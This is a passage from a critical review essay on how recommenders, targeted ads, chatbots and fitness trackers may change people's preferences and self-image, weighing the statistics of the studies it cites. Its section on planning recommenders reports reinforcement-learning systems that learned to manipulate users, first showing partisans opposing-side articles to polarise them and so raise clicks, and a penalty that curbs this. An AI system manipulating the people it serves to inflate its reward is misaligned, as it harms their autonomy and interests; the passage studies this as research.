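*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) allowed interests to change. It used "filter bubble" for a system's selection of limited content and "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interest. The paper called an interest degenerate if it drifts without limit from where it started. The degeneracy is weak if the interest may come back between excursions, and strong if it stays away.

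They proved that endless exposure to an item produces at least weak degeneracy if interest above a certain level always has a chance of rising further and interest below that level always has a chance of falling further. They describe these conditions as mild, but boredom can violate them. If Ines becomes so keen on running videos that her interest can only fall from there, the proof does not apply to her.

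In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a recommender showed five items per round for 5,000 rounds, and each click or missed click slightly changed the user's interest in that item. Four of the five recommenders quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Interests drifted faster under the recommender that knew them perfectly than under the two that had to learn them by trial and error, and they drifted slowly even under random recommendations. In this model, the user's own responses cause the drift and the recommender determines its speed. To counter the drift, the researchers suggest steadily adding new items so that the system never has to show any item indefinitely.

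More recent models vary how users respond to recommendations. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) includes confirmation bias, so a recommendation's influence depends on how it compares with what a person already believes. The model has two stable outcomes even when everyone receives the same recommendation, whereas personalisation caused the split in the two-topic example.

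*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) drops the assumption that people keep watching whatever happens. It simulates a user with an opinion of −1 who receives a feed fixed at +1. Their opinion drifts furthest if they keep clicking as before. If they click less and less, their opinion returns to −1, but they eventually get nothing from the platform. Platforms can also limit drift by mixing in random content, but *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) finds that this involves a trade-off between polarisation and engagement in a simulation of 100 users over 30 rounds.

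All these researchers wrote the response rule themselves. *SimUSER* (2025) instead used language models to play the users. When the recommender offered 50 simulated users only action and horror films, they tended to rate those genres higher after more than 20 pages. The language models may have learned from their training text that people come to like what is familiar, so the result is weak evidence about human viewers.

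### Recommenders that plan ahead

Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise its reward over a whole sequence of recommendations. Such a system might earn more reward by changing a user's preferences and then satisfying the new ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits tampering when it would have learned to recommend something different if its choices had no effect on users' later preferences.

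In one simulation, a recommender offered a user 30 political articles from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing article and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds. By assumption, showing partisans the other side's articles made them more likely to click on their own side's, up to a probability of 0.75.

Tampering could increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. If showing ten right-wing articles first raised the probability of a click on a left-wing article to 0.75, those ten would bring only one click, but the 20 left-wing articles after them would bring 15, for a total of 16. The system learned this kind of strategy. It inferred which side a user was on, showed them articles from the opposite side, and then switched to articles from their own side, which they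 had become more likely to click. It did not do this to centrists, because the assumed effect did not apply to them.

The recommender therefore exploited an effect that the researchers had built in. They based it on an experiment in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but greatly simplified it. A simpler system, which tried different sources for ten articles and then kept using the most successful one, earned similar rewards without a strategy of polarising users. The planning system still learned to tamper with users' views each time the researchers retrained it. This is a reason for caution with such systems, but not evidence that any platform's recommender behaves this way.

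In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to detect shifts in users' preferences before a company releases a new recommender. They trained a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how preferences would change under a different system. They tested it on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. They also trained a recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. The table gives the value of what users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

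| Preferences used to judge the choices | Short-sighted recommender | Planning recommender | Planning recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they began with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender looks best when judged by the preferences it helped create, but worthless when judged by users' original preferences. The penalty corrected this but cut engagement by about 30 percent, a drop that Carroll and colleagues call slight. They deliberately chose a setting in which the planner would manipulate users, and they say they can't guarantee the same results with real users.

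### How would she have changed anyway?

A penalty on drift needs an estimate of what a person's preferences would have been without the feed, because preferences change anyway. Suppose Ines's interest in running rises from 0.55 to 0.76. If she joined a running club and would have reached 0.70 without the feed, the feed added 0.06. If she was losing interest in running and would have fallen to 0.40, it added 0.36. The feed might also keep her at 0.55 when she would otherwise have lost interest. A penalty on change from her starting point would then be zero, even though the feed influenced her.

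Carroll and colleagues used a user's starting preferences as one baseline, but admitted that nobody wants a system that tries to keep people as they are. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics on their own. A recommender that stuck to the user's old profile would serve them badly. For a better baseline, Carroll and colleagues imagined a person who could see and digest everything on offer. Since no such person exists, they used a feed that picks items at random instead.

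But a random feed influences people too, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' simulation. It also reflects the catalogue, so if nine in ten videos on the app are about running, most of the videos in a random feed will be too.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences relative to a baseline, and accepts that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. A company could estimate one baseline by giving a random group of users an unpersonalised feed. Comparing this group with other users would show how much personalisation had changed people, but someone would still have to judge whether the change was bad. That judgement may depend on whether it is based on people's earlier or later preferences, a problem that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalises. Marcuse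 would add that society had already shaped the people in the comparison group.

### From a preference to a belief about oneself

None of these models has a variable for how Ines sees herself. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a user's interest determines how likely they are to click. Kasirzadeh and Evans also represent users by their click probabilities, and say they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" stand for behaviour in the moment and don't capture what people want in the long term.

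*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) comes closest to modelling a belief about oneself. Its consumer has fixed tastes but has to infer them from how much she enjoys what a company offers. Suppose Ines believes that running videos are worth 6 to her and upbeat music 2, when each is worth 4. If the app always shows her running videos with upbeat music, she expects 8 and gets 8, so she goes on overrating running however many videos she watches. She would learn faster if the app separated the two. In this model, people discover their own tastes more slowly when the company builds bundles around already popular combinations.

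The case of Valerie Peter, the student who no longer knew whether she liked leg warmers, fits this model at least as well as one in which a feed changes people's tastes. But her belief is still about goods, not about what kind of person she is.

A modeller could include self-conception by adding a variable for how strongly Ines believes "I am a runner", but would then need a rule for how that belief changes. It might follow her interest in running, or the share of running in her feed if she takes the feed as a label for herself, or it might not change at all. It could also change while her preferences stay the same, as with Brown's invented user Hao, who had always known he was attracted to men. Each rule is compatible with the same viewing log, so researchers would need evidence of what people believe about themselves to choose between them.

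## Experiments on targeted ads, chatbots and self-image

In a handful of experiments, people rated their own traits after seeing a targeted ad or talking with a chatbot. Their ratings often moved towards the trait the ad implied or towards the chatbot's personality. This is the most direct evidence on whether software can change how people see themselves. However, the participants rated themselves almost immediately afterwards, and people's ratings also shift when they only fill in the same questionnaire twice.

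### The same ad with a different explanation

In *An Audience of One*, the marketing researchers Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) showed people the same ad but gave them different, false reasons for why they were seeing it. They did this to separate the effect of an implied social label from that of the ad itself. In a passage quoted in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?*, they explained that they had "merely created the perception" that the ads matched people's behaviour.

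According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 college students spent ten minutes online, much of it on websites of their choice. They then saw an ad for Eatery 21, a made-up restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the ad was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on details such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation.

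Students who thought the ad reflected their browsing were more likely to say it suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also more likely to say they would buy a discount voucher for the restaurant. Students who thought it reflected their age and gender were no keener on the voucher than those who heard no explanation. But a student can notice that an advertiser considers her sophisticated without agreeing, so this study is better evidence of what students thought the ad implied about them than of how they saw themselves.

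The next two studies asked people about themselves. In the first, described in Oetting's *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves*, people saw an ad for a luxury watch. Those who believed it was based on their browsing rated themselves as more sophisticated than those who believed it was untargeted. In the second, the ad was for an environmentally friendly speaker. People who believed it was based on their browsing reported stronger "green" values, more interest in the speaker and more willingness to give to an environmental charity.

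The charity result matters most because trust in advertisers to find suitable products could explain why people wanted the speaker, but not why they wanted to give money to a cause. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers compared the result with an older study in which people who were called charitable after donating became more likely to donate again.

In the fourth study, the researchers tested whether the label had to fit. They advertised hot chocolate as a drink for either the outdoors or the indoors. The outdoor version did not make people with no interest in outdoor activities feel outdoorsy, even if they believed it reflected their browsing. An ad that suited such people could make them feel even less outdoorsy than before. If feeds work in the same way, they are more likely to exaggerate traits that people already see in themselves than to give them new ones. Ines might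 come to feel more like a runner, and her neighbour more like a cook. They would then become less alike, as in the model where a feed favours whichever topic a person already prefers.

The effect depended on what people believed about the ad, which counts against Marcuse's view that it made little difference whether people believed they were being addressed personally. The restaurant study also suggests that Brown's Farah would have taken her feed less personally if she had known it reflected her postcode.

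The researchers wrote in The Conversation that the ads made people feel "more 'green'" and more sophisticated, but didn't say by how much. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. Someone who is told that an ad for a luxury watch reflects her browsing, and is then asked how sophisticated she is, can easily see a connection. Telling some students that the ad reflected their age and gender was a partial safeguard, since they also knew it was targeted. But that explanation gave them less reason to think the ad revealed anything about them, and so less of a hint about the study's purpose.

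No exact replication seems to have appeared. In the closest follow-up, from 2018, a researcher named French gave women career recommendations that supposedly drew on their whole Facebook history. The recommendations influenced how the women saw themselves, especially if they attributed a recommendation to their own interests or values rather than to the system. Like Summers and colleagues, French tested neutral or flattering labels, which most people are happy to accept.

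### An insulting ad on Instagram

Advertisers also promote wrinkle creams and weight-loss plans, and some people wonder whether they have an illness after seeing an ad for its treatment. Summers and colleagues did not test unwelcome labels, but according to B&T's *Are Targeted Ads Impacting Our Self Esteem?*, they noted that earlier research had found negative labels had "minimal impact".

In *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, a master's thesis at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Petro (2020) asked students to download their Instagram data and email it in, supposedly so that a new system could choose ads for them, but the researchers deleted the data straight away. The next day, some students read that the system had matched them with three ads. Others read that it had failed to process their data and would show them ads at random.

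Everyone who saw ads saw the same first two, for food delivery and jeans, and then one for ClassPass, a fitness app, with one of two captions. The favourable caption urged students not to let the quarantine interrupt their workouts. The unfavourable one began, "Being at home all day is no excuse to be lazy!" and told them to put down the chips. A fifth group saw no ads. The students then rated how satisfied they were with their appearance from 1 to 4.

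| Caption | What students read about the ad | How personalised it seemed (1–7) | Satisfaction with appearance (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The system chose it for you | 4.38 | 2.37 |
| Favourable | The system chose it at random | 3.33 | 2.30 |
| Unfavourable | The system chose it for you | 3.74 | 2.01 |
| Unfavourable | The system chose it at random | 4.08 | 2.62 |
| No ad | – | – | 2.35 |

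Among students who saw the unfavourable caption, those who read that the ad was for them were 0.61 points less satisfied with their appearance. That is about 0.85 standard deviations, a large difference for a single ad. Petro took this result as partial support for the idea that an unflattering ad can temporarily shift how people see themselves.

That reading is doubtful, because neither group differed significantly from the students who saw no ad. Compared with those students, the group that read that the ad was chosen for them scored 0.34 points lower, and the group that read that it was random scored 0.27 points higher. Nearly half of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from an unexpectedly high score among students who had no reason to take the insult personally. With 120 students in five groups, differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Petro also measured satisfaction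 with appearance only once, after the ads, so the experiment can't show that any student's view of themselves changed, or that a change would have been temporary.

The students' beliefs about the ads are a bigger problem. The favourable caption seemed more personalised to students who read that the system had chosen it for them, yet their satisfaction barely differed from that of students who thought it was random. With the unfavourable caption, the explanation made no significant difference to how personalised the ad seemed, but satisfaction did differ. If the label caused the effect, satisfaction should have differed with the favourable caption instead, where the explanation changed what students believed. Petro suggests that students may have protected themselves by dismissing an insult as a malfunction. That could explain why they denied that the ad was personal, but students who dismissed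 the insult shouldn't have felt worse because of it.

Petro also tested why targeted ads might affect people. Earlier experiments had found that people adjust their views of themselves more when they have an audience, and Petro proposed that a targeted ad reminds people that someone may have seen what they did online. Students rated how much the ad system, Instagram's employees, advertisers, the researchers and their own followers would associate them with the ad. Students who read that the ad was for them did not feel significantly more visible, and feeling visible did not predict satisfaction with appearance. Self-esteem did not change the ads' effect. In the main analysis, it also didn't matter whether students attributed the ad to themselves or to the system.

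These null results don't rule out the proposed explanations, because the groups were small and students had largely rejected the key piece of information. Also, only 145 of the 298 students in the first stage sent their data before the experiment began, and several of the others told the researchers they had changed their minds about sharing it. Those who stayed may have been unusually relaxed about companies drawing conclusions from their behaviour.

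### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

A chatbot can influence people without targeting them. It displays something like a personality in conversation, and people may come to see their own personalities as more like the chatbot's. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on 92 American adults, with an average age of 39, in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*.

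The participants rated how well each of 20 traits, 12 positive and 8 negative, described them, using a slider from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes, nine on average. Li and colleagues randomly gave half of them a list of personal topics to discuss, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the other half impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. Afterwards, the participants rated themselves again.

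To measure the chatbot's personality, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o complete the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. The experiment only requires that people perceive a personality in the chatbot, whether or not it has one. The participants also rated the chatbot, and on average their ratings closely matched its answers.

Li and colleagues then added up the gaps between a person's ratings and the chatbot's across all 20 traits. Dividing their totals by 20 gives the average gap per trait, in points on the slider. The table shows these averages, with changes calculated before rounding.

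| Gap between | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant and chatbot, personal topics | 20.9 | 19.2 | −1.8 |
| Participant and chatbot, impersonal topics | 22.7 | 21.9 | −0.8 |
| Two participants, personal topics | 26.6 | 25.3 | −1.3 |

People who discussed personal topics moved 1.8 points closer to the chatbot on a typical trait, which is barely visible on a 100-point slider. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations, usually considered small. A person's first and second ratings of a trait differed by an average of 7.8 points, so most of the change in ratings was not movement towards the chatbot.

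Li and colleagues concluded that people aligned with the chatbot when they discussed personal topics but not when they discussed impersonal ones. The second half of that conclusion is shaky, because the 0.8-point shift in the impersonal group falls short of statistical significance only after a correction for multiple comparisons. It is safer to say that the personal group moved about one point further than the impersonal group, since participants were randomly assigned to topics.

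The researchers checked whether the chatbot had simply told people what they were like. Only 13 of 1,919 turns of conversation explicitly mentioned the measured traits, so direct praise or criticism is unlikely to explain much. In the personal group, 33 of 46 people said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. People who talked for longer moved further towards the chatbot, but they chose how long to talk after the first five minutes. The extra time may have influenced them, or people who were already warming to the chatbot may have kept talking.

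The 1.3-point fall in the gap between participants is the only direct evidence here that people's views of themselves converged. The statistical test overstates how certain this result is, because Li and colleagues treated the gaps between all 1,035 pairs of people in the personal group as independent. Each of the 46 people belongs to 45 pairs, so one person who moves towards the middle can shrink 45 gaps at once. A test based on the 46 people would have given a much less certain result. Li and colleagues also ran the test only on the group with personal topics, so it doesn't show whether people in the impersonal group became more alike too.

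### Convergence without a conversation

Li and colleagues based their procedure on a study of human conversation by Christopher Welker and others, *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations* (2024). In groups of four, 96 people held ten-minute conversations with one another. Partners' descriptions of themselves became more alike, and the more they converged, the more the partners enjoyed talking and wanted to do so again. But everyone in the experiment had a conversation, so there was no control group to show what would have happened without one.

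Izuma and Kakinuma (2025), in *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations*, supplied the missing comparison by testing people who did not talk to anyone. Participants rated themselves on 60 traits, did about ten minutes of arithmetic and then rated themselves again. Their ratings still converged. Ratings also converged when people rated how positive each trait was instead of how well it described them. Even one person's ratings of herself and another person's opinions of the traits converged.

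Izuma and Kakinuma attribute this to noise, because people place a slider more consistently with practice. Suppose Ines thinks of herself as 70 out of 100 for cheerfulness, and the chatbot scores her at 75. The first time, she is off by 10 points in either direction and puts the slider at 60 or 80, which is 15 or 5 points from the chatbot's score, an average of 10. The second time, she is off by only 5 points and puts it at 65 or 75, which is 10 or 0 points away, an average of 5. She appears to have moved 5 points closer to the chatbot's score, but her opinion of herself has not changed.

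In *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma* (2025), Welker, Wheatley and Meyer, three of the original researchers, accepted the criticism and recruited 64 people to rate themselves twice, at least a day apart, without a conversation in between. Their ratings also converged, but less than those of people who had talked. The difference was 0.54 standard deviations over all the conversations and 0.28 after the first one. Single conversations also moved people closer to the typical self-description, while the comparison group showed no clear shift toward it.

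This is fairly good evidence that conversation adds something, but Welker and colleagues recruited the comparison group after the original experiment, so they could not randomly assign people to it. Encouragingly, a student thesis from a critic's laboratory reached a similar conclusion. 森﨑's *自己間整合における会話要因の検証* (2025; roughly, "Testing the role of conversation in inter-self alignment"), which Izuma supervised, pooled three of the datasets and found that conversation still made a difference after adjusting for which researchers had run the study and how far apart people had started.

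Li and colleagues had no group that rated themselves twice without a conversation. They argue that noise can't explain their result, because both groups filled in the questionnaire twice and only the personal group moved significantly. That argument can support only the one-point difference between the groups, not the full 1.8 points. Even the one-point difference is open to doubt, because someone who has just spent nine minutes describing her hopes and fears may have a clearer idea of herself, and so place the slider more consistently, than someone who has been discussing cats.

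Regression to the mean could have a similar effect. People who give an unusually high or low rating the first time tend to give one closer to average the second time, which brings them closer to the chatbot if its ratings are close to average. If this explained the result, people who started furthest from the chatbot should have moved most. Li and colleagues found only a weak, statistically non-significant relationship of this kind. This is some evidence against regression to the mean, but a sample of 92 people is too small to rule it out.

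Participants may also have seemed to become more like GPT-4o because a pleasant conversation made them feel better about themselves. Developers train chatbots to be friendly and helpful, so GPT-4o probably scored high on most of the positive traits and low on the negative ones. If so, anyone who rated themselves more favourably after the conversation would have moved closer to its scores. Participants who moved further towards the chatbot also enjoyed the conversation more. Li and colleagues think the growing similarity made the conversation enjoyable, but a good mood could equally have raised people's ratings of both the conversation and themselves.

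To decide between these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots with different personalities. If people came to see themselves as more reserved after talking with a reserved chatbot and more outgoing after talking with an outgoing one, neither noise nor a good mood would explain it. Researchers could also have one group write alone about the same personal topics, to measure how much of the effect comes from reflecting on oneself, and another group talk with human strangers, to test whether a chatbot influences people more than another person does.

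The comparison with people matters to the flattening critique because ordinary conversation also seems to make people's descriptions of themselves more typical. Li and colleagues point out that people usually talk with a variety of friends and relatives, whereas millions may talk with the same chatbot. Small effects in the same direction could make a whole population more alike, even if each conversation influenced people no more than a chat with a neighbour. But the effects would have to last and add up, and people would have to keep talking with chatbots that have similar personalities.

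### From one sitting to everyday use

Psychologists distinguish a person's more stable beliefs about herself from her "working self-concept", the part of her self-image on her mind at a given moment. Ines may have thought of herself as shy for twenty years and still feel outgoing for an hour after a good party. Petro expected ads to affect the working self-concept, and Li and colleagues describe their result as a short-term shift. Participants in these experiments did not rate themselves again the next day or a month later.

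People's views of themselves also vary in ordinary life. In *Identity in interaction*, researchers asked participants up to 80 times how they saw themselves and how they thought others saw them. About 30 percent of the variation in how people saw themselves came from changes within the same person over time. A shift of a point or two after a chatbot conversation may be no larger than the shifts that follow a compliment or a bad night's sleep.

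Repetition could make a small effect matter. Petro suggests that someone who keeps seeing ads implying that she is unfit may think of herself that way more readily, until even a neutral gym ad brings the idea to mind. But people might also get used to the message and stop noticing it, as they do with many ads. Ines's feed mixes running videos with anxiety videos, and the labels they imply could compete. An experiment with a single exposure can't show which of these happens.

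People using a feed also rarely get the explanation that Summers and colleagues gave their participants. Many online ads carry an AdChoices icon to show that they reflect a person's past behaviour, but Oetting cites a 2015 report that fewer than one in ten people knew what it meant. Another survey put awareness of the icon at 37 percent. Summers and colleagues expected real targeting to have stronger effects than their invented matches because it would be more accurate, but only if people noticed the targeting. Instagram's topic labels may make users notice it more often, but Ines can't tell from them whether the system chose a post because of what she watched or because of what similar users watched.

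A platform could test the effect of these explanations on real users by showing two groups the same recommended videos with different reasons attached. One group would read that a video reflected what they had watched, and the other that it was popular in their area. Researchers would ask both groups to describe themselves in their own words before the trial, after a month, and several weeks after the explanations stopped. If only the first group began to mention topics from the videos more often, such as running or anxiety, and still did so at the end, the explanations would probably have changed how they saw themselves.

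## Experiments that altered or added tracker readings

If Ines walks 4,000 steps instead of her usual 7,000 and feels worse about herself that evening, the cause may be the number on her watch, the lack of exercise, or the cold that kept her indoors. Researchers can isolate the number's effect by falsifying it. If two similar groups walk equally far but one sees a lower count, a difference in how they feel probably comes from the count. Researchers can also show accurate readings to only half the participants, which tests the effect of seeing a number at all.

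### Four weeks of false step counts

In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023) gave Apple Watches to 162 adults on the American West Coast for five weeks. The participants got most of their exercise from walking and had little experience with trackers. They believed they were helping to develop a more accurate tracker.

For the first week, the watch recorded steps without showing them. For the next four weeks, 41 people saw their true count, 40 saw a count 40 percent too low, and 40 saw one 40 percent too high. Someone who walked 7,000 steps would see 7,000, 4,200 or 9,800, depending on their group. The remaining 41 people saw their true count and also took a short online course about attitudes to exercise.

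The table shows how the first three groups changed on average after the counts appeared. The p-value is the probability that the low and true groups would differ by at least as much as they did if the false count had no effect.

| Measure | True count | 40% too low | 40% too high | p-value, low vs. true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one's activity is adequate (1–7) | +0.29 | −0.16 | +0.14 | 0.01 |
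| Self-esteem (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mental health (1–5) | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.03 |
| Negative mood (1–5) | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Healthy produce eaten (survey score) | +0.38 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.005 |
| High-fat food eaten (survey score) | −0.37 | +0.20 | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | −2.36 | +1.70 | +0.95 | 0.048 |
| Resting heart rate (beats per minute) | +0.76 | +3.90 | +3.55 | 0.049 |
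| Steps per day | +211 | 0 | −275 | 0.67 |

Compared with people who saw accurate step counts, those who saw deflated counts came to think less of their activity and of themselves, and reported eating worse. Their blood pressure and heart rate also rose by comparison. They walked as much as before, so less walking can't explain these differences. People who saw inflated counts did not come to think their activity was more adequate than people who saw accurate counts did, and most of their other results were similar too.

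Zahrt and colleagues suggest that 7,000 and 9,800 steps may seem similar because both fall short of the familiar 10,000-step target, whereas 4,200 seems low. If so, people were comparing the count with a standard they already had in mind. The heart rates don't fit this explanation well, because they rose almost as much in the high group as in the low one. The researchers also compared each false count only with the true one, so they didn't directly test whether low counts affected people more than high counts.

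Much of the gap between the low and true groups comes from improvement among people who saw true counts. Their mental health score, for instance, rose by 0.15 points, while the low group's fell by only 0.04. True counts may have been good news to people who had underestimated how active they were, and low counts may have mainly deprived people of that news rather than harmed them. But no group went all five weeks without a count, so some of the improvement could have come from taking part in a study or answering the same questions repeatedly. Both groups did those things, so the comparison between them is still fair.

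The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. They compared the low and true groups on 18 outcomes. Seven had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. The whole pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident, though the outcomes are related to one another. None of the seven would remain significant after the simplest correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, and the uncorrected p-values for blood pressure and heart rate were only just below 0.05.

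The results may also depend on the sample. The participants averaged 7,066 steps a day in the first week, against an American average of 4,774, and a true count might discourage someone who walks less. The data are from 2017 to 2019, and people who have since worn a tracker for years may respond differently from newcomers. The researchers also excluded 45 people, 11 of whom strongly suspected that their counts were false. Excluding those 11 made sense for measuring the effect of a count that people believe, but it removed the participants who had most clearly kept their own judgement.

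Zahrt and colleagues came closer to measuring self-conception than most tracker researchers. Their adequacy scale included a question about how beneficial people thought their current level of activity was for their health. The belief "I don't move enough" is about oneself, and it covers more than one afternoon. After four weeks, the low group scored 0.40 points lower on this scale than the true group, roughly a third of a standard deviation. The gap in self-esteem was about as large in standard deviations, but self-esteem was measured with a single question. The researchers did not ask participants whether they thought of themselves as active people, and although they mention that a "healthy identity" might lead people to eat better, they did not measure it.

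The course gives another reason to distinguish people's opinion of their activity from their opinion of themselves. It used three videos to explain that beliefs about exercise can affect health, and included tasks in which people were asked to count things like housework as activity and congratulate themselves for it. People who took the course raised their adequacy ratings by 0.61 points, about twice as much as people who saw only true counts, but their self-esteem did not rise. Because they knew which attitude the researchers were recommending, some may have adjusted their answers to match. Even so, the result suggests that people can interpret the same true number differently depending on how they have learned to judge it.

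### When counting makes walking feel like work

Etkin (2016), in *The hidden cost of personal quantification*, tested what happens when people can see how much they have coloured, walked or read. In two walking experiments, both shorter than the watch study, participants walked more when they could see their steps, but they enjoyed walking less. Participants in the watch study did not walk more once they could see their steps.

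*Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes all six experiments. In one, 95 students recorded their thoughts about a day's walking. Etkin offered some of them a pedometer, which all but four accepted, and told them to check it regularly. She gave the others a pedometer with its display taped over, so that only the researchers could read the count, and told them she only wanted to know whether it was comfortable. The students who saw their counts walked farther than the others and enjoyed it less.

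Having to check a pedometer all day could itself be a chore, so Etkin ran a similar experiment with 100 people and told some of them to look only if they wanted to. Of these, 71 percent later said they had checked regularly. As before, people who could see their counts walked farther and enjoyed it less. They also said walking felt more like work, and they were less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

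Etkin thinks counting reduces enjoyment because it draws attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel more like work. To test this, she had 310 people read for eight minutes. Page counts made reading less enjoyable for people who were told it was fun or told nothing about it, but not for people who were told it was useful and educational. In another experiment, some people had to remember an eight-digit number while they read. They read less but didn't enjoy reading any less, so distraction alone doesn't seem to explain the effect of counting.

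The loss of interest also continued briefly after the page counts were removed. When 236 people read for two more minutes without counts, those who had seen them earlier read less than those who had not. In the last experiment, 66 people read for eight minutes and could then continue or stop. Those who could check their progress had read more pages but were less likely to continue. Etkin took this as a sign of weaker motivation, but having read more, they may also have been more tired or felt they had done enough.

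No one appears to have repeated these experiments directly. Flora and Brown (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, criticised them on behalf of behaviour analysis, a branch of psychology that depends on counting what people do. They objected that Etkin paid the participants, that no task except walking lasted more than ten minutes, and that people mostly rated their enjoyment near the middle of the scale. They also pointed out that the variation within groups was often more than twice the difference between groups. The effects are therefore modest, but they could still be real, since many real effects in psychology are no larger.

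Flora and Brown then surveyed 34 keen cyclists, 32 of whom used a bike computer. On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, cyclists at a training camp in Mallorca gave an average of 4.9 when asked whether the computer made cycling more enjoyable, and members of an Ohio triathlon club gave 6.0. Flora and Brown concluded that their survey refutes the claim that measurement undermines enjoyment, but it can't, because cyclists whose computers spoiled their rides may have stopped using them, and nobody compared the same cyclists with and without one. The result fits Etkin's finding that counting is harmless when people already see an activity as a means to something else, since a triathlete may be riding to train and may want to know her speed for the same reason.

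Other studies examine how people decide to start tracking. Pettinico and Milne (2017), in *Living by the numbers*, found that people expected to feel more motivated when they could quantify a change they wanted to make, though the effect was weaker among older people. Someone deciding whether to buy a tracker may expect this motivation but not foresee enjoying the activity less. In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024) found that people prefer to quantify behaviour they consider important and controllable. Colouring simple shapes is not very important and has little in common with training for a race, so experiments that use it may be a poor guide to how people react to the trackers they choose.

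The watch study lasted longer but is a less direct comparison. After four weeks of true counts, participants reported no clear change in positive mood and slightly better mental health. They weren't asked whether they still enjoyed walking, so the study doesn't show whether the effect Etkin found wears off.

Etkin measured enjoyment and behaviour, but not whether people stopped thinking of themselves as readers or walkers. The results also don't show value capture, since someone can find reading tedious when pages are counted without coming to value the page count for its own sake.

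### False sleep scores

Few people know how many steps they have taken until they check a device, so they have little reason to doubt a false count. But they usually wake with some idea of how they slept. In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) tried to override that impression with false readings. They asked 50 students how deeply they had slept, attached sensors to them, and claimed that the sensors could show how much of the previous night they had spent in REM sleep. They explained that 20 to 25 percent was normal and that people below that range did worse on tests of learning and memory, then told some students their figure was 16.2 percent and others that it was 28.7 percent.

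The students then heard a series of digits, one every 1.6 seconds, and had to add each digit to the one before it. Those given the bad reading averaged 22 correct answers out of 50, and those given the good reading averaged 35. How well the students thought they had slept did not predict their scores.

In that experiment, the person giving the test knew which reading each student had received. Draganich and Erdal therefore ran a second one with 114 students, in which someone unaware of the study's hypotheses gave the tests. The gap fell by half, with students given the good reading averaging 32 and the others 26. When asked for words beginning with each of three letters, students with the good reading averaged 51 words in total, against 44 for the others. The readings made no significant difference to how many digits students could remember or how quickly they could match symbols to numbers.

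The second experiment also included two groups that rated their sleep but received no reading. Their ratings did not significantly predict their scores, and Draganich and Erdal concluded from this that students had not simply acted out what they thought the study was about. That doesn't follow, since students in the other groups had heard that people with little REM sleep do worse, and those given the bad reading may have tried less hard because they expected to fail. No outside team appears to have repeated the study.

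The students may not have given up their own judgement entirely. On the word test, those who got the bad reading did better if they had felt well rested, but among those who got the good reading, how rested they had felt made no difference. Draganich and Erdal suggest that people resist an unwelcome reading more than a welcome one. This is plausible, but the pattern appeared on only one of the four tests.

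People with insomnia may be more vulnerable to a bad score because they already worry about their sleep. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia*, told 22 people with insomnia on three consecutive mornings that they had slept well or badly. Their movements at night indicated that they had slept no differently before good feedback than before bad, but they had more negative thoughts after being told they had slept badly.

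Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, used a procedure closer to waking up with a smartwatch. They gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that showed a false reading of their sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, at their usual rising time. Participants reported how they felt just before seeing it, twice during the day, and in the evening. By the evening, those who had seen a bad reading felt less alert than those who had seen a good one, by 0.79 standard deviations, and sleepier by 0.55. But they did not react significantly more slowly on a computer test (a difference of 0.12).

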